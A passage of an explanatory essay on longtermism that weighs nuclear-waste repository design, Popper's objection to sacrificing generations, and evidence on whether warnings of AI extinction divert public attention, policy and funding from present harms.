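The United Nations adopted a nonbinding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take more account of the long term, took note of a proposal for a special envoy, and agreed to review progress at a meeting in 2028, which will mostly consist of governments reporting on themselves. Little that has happened since the declaration was adopted can be confidently traced to it. The European Union got its first commissioner for intergenerational fairness in December 2024, but the Commission's president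 had announced the post five days before the UN adopted the text.

### Sealing the waste or watching over it

These short lives are the best argument for protection that needs no upkeep. Suppose a store above ground needs new containers every century, and each time there is a 90% chance that people will provide them. The chance that they do so every time is 35% over a thousand years and about one in 38,000 over ten thousand years. A sealed repository avoids this problem. In Tarsney's model, its effect is unusually persistent because few later events would undo it.

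Sealing also makes mistakes harder to correct, and people have already made some. Germany put about 126,000 drums of waste into an old salt mine at Asse between 1967 and 1978. Water has been leaking in since 1988, and the government now plans to remove the drums. Miners had already hollowed out much of Asse, so its leaks are weak evidence about sites that engineers choose and dig for waste. But WIPP was such a site, and in 2014 a drum burst there because workers elsewhere had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, which reacted with the waste. WIPP stopped taking shipments for about three years. The accident happened 15 years into a 10,000-year plan, while there were still staff at the site to deal with it.

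Scientists can also disagree about the barriers. In Sweden, which plans to use similar canisters, some researchers argued that copper corrodes faster than the designers believed. In 2018, a court advised the government to withhold approval until the waste company addressed this concern. The government approved the repository in 2022 after further studies, and construction began in January 2025.

A repository can stay open for a time so that people can find such errors, much as the ozone treaty let its members revise its limits. France requires its planned repository to remain reversible for at least a century. But waiting has a risk of its own. In an invented example, a repository has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a century of monitoring would cut this to 1%. If q is the chance that society falls apart or loses interest before anybody seals the tunnels, and an open repository is as harmful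 as a flawed one, waiting is safer only when

q + (1 - q) × 1% < 5%,

which means when q is below about 4%. Finland might reasonably accept those odds. The Sandia experts, some of whom doubted that anyone would control WIPP for 200 years, might not.

### Small doses and present dangers

Bernard Cohen, a physicist on the Boston team, long argued that society spends far too much protecting people from nuclear waste, because the same money would save many more lives elsewhere. EPA designed its original limits so that 100,000 tonnes of spent fuel would cause no more than 1,000 cancer deaths in 10,000 years, or an average of one every ten years. Even this figure may be too high, because it assumes that very small doses do harm in proportion to their size, which some scientists dispute. A future cure for cancer would also lower it.

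Suppose that a better design cost $10 billion and prevented all 1,000 deaths. That is $10 million per death prevented, close to what American agencies will pay today, so the spending is defensible if distant lives count equally. The same money spent on vitamin A supplements, at $3,000 a life, would save more than three million children. But much of the money for spent fuel came from a charge on nuclear electricity that Congress set aside for disposing of the waste, so it isn't available for vitamin A.

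The objection is more convincing when the present danger is also nuclear waste. At Hanford in Washington State, 177 ageing underground tanks hold about 200 million litres of waste from making plutonium, and some of them leak. The office that pays for WIPP also pays for Hanford, so extra spending to prevent very unlikely leaks thousands of years from now can delay work on leaks happening now.

Yucca Mountain has cost Americans about $15 billion but holds no waste. Nevada's opposition did more to stop it than the million-year standard did. About 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain in temporary storage, according to Joule Post. Taxpayers have paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government broke its promise to start collecting the fuel in 1998.

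## Do warnings of distant catastrophe take attention from present harm?

Critics say that people who warn of distant catastrophes draw attention away from people who are suffering now. At Hanford, for example, work on tanks that are already leaking competes for money with work on leaks thousands of years away. The complaint combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

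| Claim about the warnings | What would support it |
|---|---|
| They reduce public concern about present problems | People who hear them come to care less about those problems |
| They take money | Donors or governments would otherwise have spent it on present problems |
| They take political time | Officials drop or delay work on present harms |
| They lower the moral standing of people alive now | People come to accept harm to the living for the sake of later generations |

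### Sacrificing one generation for another

The claim about moral standing is older than the debate about AI. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 talk in Brussels, Popper attacked politicians who start from a picture of the ideal society and treat everyone who lives before it as a means of getting there. He argued that science can't settle which ideal is right and that any ideal takes a long time to reach, so a leader who wants to keep pursuing one has to silence everyone who might change the goal. Popper insisted that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and he recommended working against evils that people can see and agree about, such as poverty and disease.

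He gave two reasons that apply beyond politics. One is that the sacrifices would never end, because each generation would owe the same to the next. The other is that benefiting more people doesn't strengthen the case for sacrifice, since nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness.

The argument about endless sacrifice is strong only when the sacrifice is heavy, as it would be if every generation gave up half its income and lived in hardship for successors who would do the same. Spending 1% of income on making the world safer is a small sacrifice, and every generation after the first also inherits the safety that earlier ones paid for.

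Popper's view about numbers contradicts strong longtermism, which relies on the enormous number of future people. But preventing extinction is different from building a utopia. In the same talk, Popper warned that the new atomic weapons might destroy civilisation, and nuclear war is a concrete evil by his test. His argument therefore allows work to prevent nuclear war, as long as nobody uses the happiness of trillions of future people to justify hardship today.

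In 2020 Masrani quoted Popper against a draft in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people comparing actions can often "simply ignore" the effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Masrani objected that there will always be a next thousand years, so people who followed this advice could neglect one another forever. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* adds that ignoring short-term effects would destroy people's means of making moral and scientific progress.

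Longtermists replied that the sentence described a shortcut for ranking options and did not permit anyone to do harm. They also said that events this century matter a great deal to them because they shape what comes later. *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020) accepts Masrani's warning about utopianism but rejects his objection to expected value.

The reply about shaping the future gives a reason to help living people only when their welfare is useful to later ones. A dying man with no family has little influence on the year 3000, but most people think he deserves care. Duties that don't depend on the total amount of good protect him better. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that such duties become insignificant when the stakes are high enough. On this view, someone can believe that preventing extinction would do the most good and still think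 it wrong to abandon a patient to work on it.

Schwitzgebel makes a milder complaint in *Against Longtermism* (2022). He worries that fantasies about the remote future could become "an excuse to look past the needs and interests" of people living now. He also thinks it reasonable to care most about one's family, then about neighbours and compatriots, and only dimly about descendants sixty generations away. He still supports work to prevent extinction.

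Chappell answers in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* that the people he knows who worry most about the far future also seem to do the most for the global poor and for farm animals. Schwitzgebel granted that this was a factual question. But Chappell's acquaintances are weak evidence, because they belong to the effective altruism movement, which did much of its early work on global poverty. They may have cared about the poor before they cared about the far future, and might have given more if they had never heard of extinction risk. Chappell also fears the opposite effect, that talk of "grandiose fantasies" discourages people from taking extinction seriously. Neither Chappell nor Schwitzgebel measured how often either effect occurs.

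### The dispute over AI

The argument became much more prominent in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

Critics responded within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from the problems that regulation should solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It also suggested that such fears help technology companies by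 encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

That last suggestion is doubtful, because company executives have also complained of distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting nearer problems be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. A company can use talk of extinction to make its product sound powerful, or dismiss it to avoid strict rules, so we can't tell from companies' interests which side is right.

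*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers. It also criticizes wealthy people in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer countries, and gives political misinformation in Kenya as an example of a harm that has already happened.

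The philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the warnings against *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Dismissing the danger therefore requires much stronger evidence than investigating it. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks one community working on present and future risks together would waste less of both. His principle is a good reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it doesn't settle how much, or who would lose by it.

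*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says it is "simply" untrue that warnings of distant catastrophe distract from present harm, but the Zurich experiments it relies on support a narrower conclusion.

### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

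In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

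| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential disaster | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
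| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results for present harms are increases, but only the February increase is clearly more than chance. The headlines may have made people slightly more wary of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so the experiments are better evidence against a large distraction effect than against a small one.

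In the June experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. The likelihood comparison is slightly biased against extinction, because someone who expects a disaster in 2060 should rate it unlikely in the next ten years.

The ratings also don't force anyone to choose between dangers. A participant can give every danger a ten, but a minister with time for only one bill has to leave something out. Reading five headlines takes only a few minutes, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones.

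*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in the institutions that set agendas, fund research and write regulations. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

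### Is there a fixed stock of worry?

Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear drives out an old one. Covid-19 tested this idea by giving nearly everyone something new to fear. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) reviews evidence that people discussed climate change less on Twitter and in the news after the pandemic began, and that attention later recovered towards its earlier level. Research that combined surveys with Twitter and news data found much stronger evidence for a limited pool of attention than for a limited pool of worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed Britons in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and likewise found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen.

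This difference makes sense because a person can acquire a new worry without giving up an old one, but a front page has room for only a few stories. Even in the news, the effect on other AI topics depends on whether total coverage of AI grows. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles about AI each week, none of them about extinction, and then starts running two that are. Other AI topics lose two articles if the total stays at ten, but gain three if interest in AI raises it to fifteen.

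Coverage of AI grew sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But that language covers job losses and fraud as well as extinction.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied which AI dangers journalists wrote about. They collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles. Societal risks were the most common category, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, ahead of environmental ones, so they made up at most a fifth of the total. They did not dominate the news, though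 they may have displaced some other stories. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from reading nearly three quarters of the articles they had selected, which could have affected the ranking.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks, which it treats as one category. Israeli and Indian outlets emphasised these risks less than American, British, South African and Australian outlets did.

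Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to extinction messages and ranked them fourth.

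Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method forces people to choose. But it measures which message appeals to people, not whether hearing about extinction makes them care less about jobs. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want stronger action on AI, including on extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for it. If campaigners follow this advice, they will be using present harms to draw attention to distant ones, the reverse of what the critics fear.

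### Laws and summits

Even when public interest is low, warnings of distant catastrophe could distract politicians, who may listen more to scientists and company heads than to voters. A parliament can also pass only a limited number of bills in a year, so it is more plausible that distant risks displace present harms in parliament than in public opinion.

The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international and national bodies were already handling present harms. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary said its researchers were not there to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. But the institute also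 gained a team working on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse, so its narrower remit still included some present harms.

American policy offers less support for the claim that these warnings take attention from present harm. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous systems. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. That May, the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. Congress had not passed a comparable law on extinction by then.

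In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. People treated unfairly by such software would have to wait longer for protection. But the Commission was responding to missing technical standards and complaints from industry, and fear of human extinction played no obvious part.

None of these cases shows what politicians would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. They might have passed stronger rules on bias, or they might have paid less attention to AI altogether. But the cases are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that concern about extinction takes all attention away from other problems.

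### What the money would otherwise have done

Money spent on preventing extinction has an opportunity cost, which is the good it would have done elsewhere. For example, $100 million could instead have saved about 33,000 children through vitamin A supplements, at $3,000 per life saved.

Strong longtermism can justify almost any sacrifice in the present. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* shows this using Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that health charities save a life for about $4,000 and that the future may hold 10^24 lives. On those figures, spending a year's US economic output would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about five in a quadrillion.

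Actual spending is nowhere near this. The table gives rough amounts, and the last row depends on a very broad definition of preventing catastrophe.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| International aid for health, 2024 | $49.6 billion |
| International aid for health, 2025 | $39.1 billion |
| Charitable grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, 2024 | perhaps $150 million |
| Public and private investment in dealing with climate change, 2023 | $1.9 trillion |

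The health figures are estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the climate figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group. Nobody keeps official accounts of spending on AI risk, and the estimate for it leaves out what governments and AI companies spend. That spending has very probably grown since 2024. Even so, health aid fell by $10.5 billion in one year, about 70 times the estimated grants for AI risk.

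Extinction research didn't cause that fall. Most of it came from the American government's cuts to foreign aid. Britain also decided in 2025 to lower its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to spend more on defence. The British government was clearly taking money from people in need because it feared a catastrophe, but that catastrophe was a war with Russia, which it considered a near-term danger.

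The loss to present causes depends on what each donor would otherwise have done with the money. A million dollars spent on vitamin A, or something equally effective, could save about 333 children. If a tenth of the money would have gone to such causes, the expected loss is 33 children, and if four fifths would have, it is 267. A technology company that cut its safety research would probably spend the money on new products. Its owners could have given that money to the poor instead, but the same is true of the money they spend on advertising.

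The trade-off is most direct when one donor pays for both kinds of work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds research on AI and pandemics as well as health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. In 2021 it planned to give those charities $500 million in 2022. It cut the 2022 figure to $350 million after its main donors' wealth fell, then planned about $100 million a year for 2023 to 2025. Because the donors had less wealth, the cuts alone don't prove that money moved to AI and pandemic research, but any money they spend on that research is unavailable to the health charities.

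Organisations that study present harms from AI did not obviously lose funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year in a grant from 2021 and about $443,000 a year in one from August 2023, after the extinction statement. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies such harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society. These are only a few funders, and they might have given more if nobody had been discussing extinction, but a sudden loss of money would have shown up in these figures.

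### Measures that help both

Defenders of the warnings often reply that the same measures protect people now and later, so there is little reason to argue. The ozone treaty prevented skin cancers among people already alive. Laboratories that can detect a new virus also help with ordinary outbreaks.

Longtermists disagree about how far this is true. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias have argued that longtermism makes hardly any practical difference, because the danger of extinction is near enough to worry people who care only about themselves and their grandchildren. The forecaster Eli Lifland objects that if later generations don't count, preventing extinction is not much better value than the best health charities. If he is right, anyone who wants to put preventing extinction first needs the distant future as a reason.

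Chappell's presumption in favour of wealth and knowledge implies that what is good now is usually good later. Schwitzgebel doubts this and compares humanity to a person deciding whether to have a third beer, which is pleasant now and harmful later. Both patterns are common, so each measure has to be judged separately.

Some measures against distant catastrophe clearly do not reduce present harm. A remote shelter does nothing for a child with malaria, and keeping a waste repository safe for its last 9,000 years does nothing for anyone alive today. Research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people may not help a job applicant whom a biased program has rejected.

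A measure that helps both groups can also be a poor choice if splitting the money between specialised projects would do more good. In this invented example, a donor has $10 million.

| Use of the money | Lives saved now | Reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | 3,300 | none |
| Remote shelter | none | 3 in a billion |
| Half to each | 1,650 | 1.5 in a billion |
| Disease laboratories | 2,000 | 2 in a billion |

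On both counts, the laboratories do better than splitting the money, so a donor who cares about both goals should prefer them. If the laboratories saved only 1,000 lives and lowered the risk by one in a billion, they would still help both groups, but splitting the money would help each group more.

Measures are most likely to pass this test when the expensive part serves both purposes. A laboratory can use the same staff and machines for influenza and an engineered virus. Inspectors with access to an AI company's systems could check them for bias and dangerous abilities during the same visit, although they would need different tests and probably different experts. The saving is much smaller when the two purposes share little more than a name. "AI safety", for example, can cover both unfair hiring software and the control of machines that nobody has built yet.
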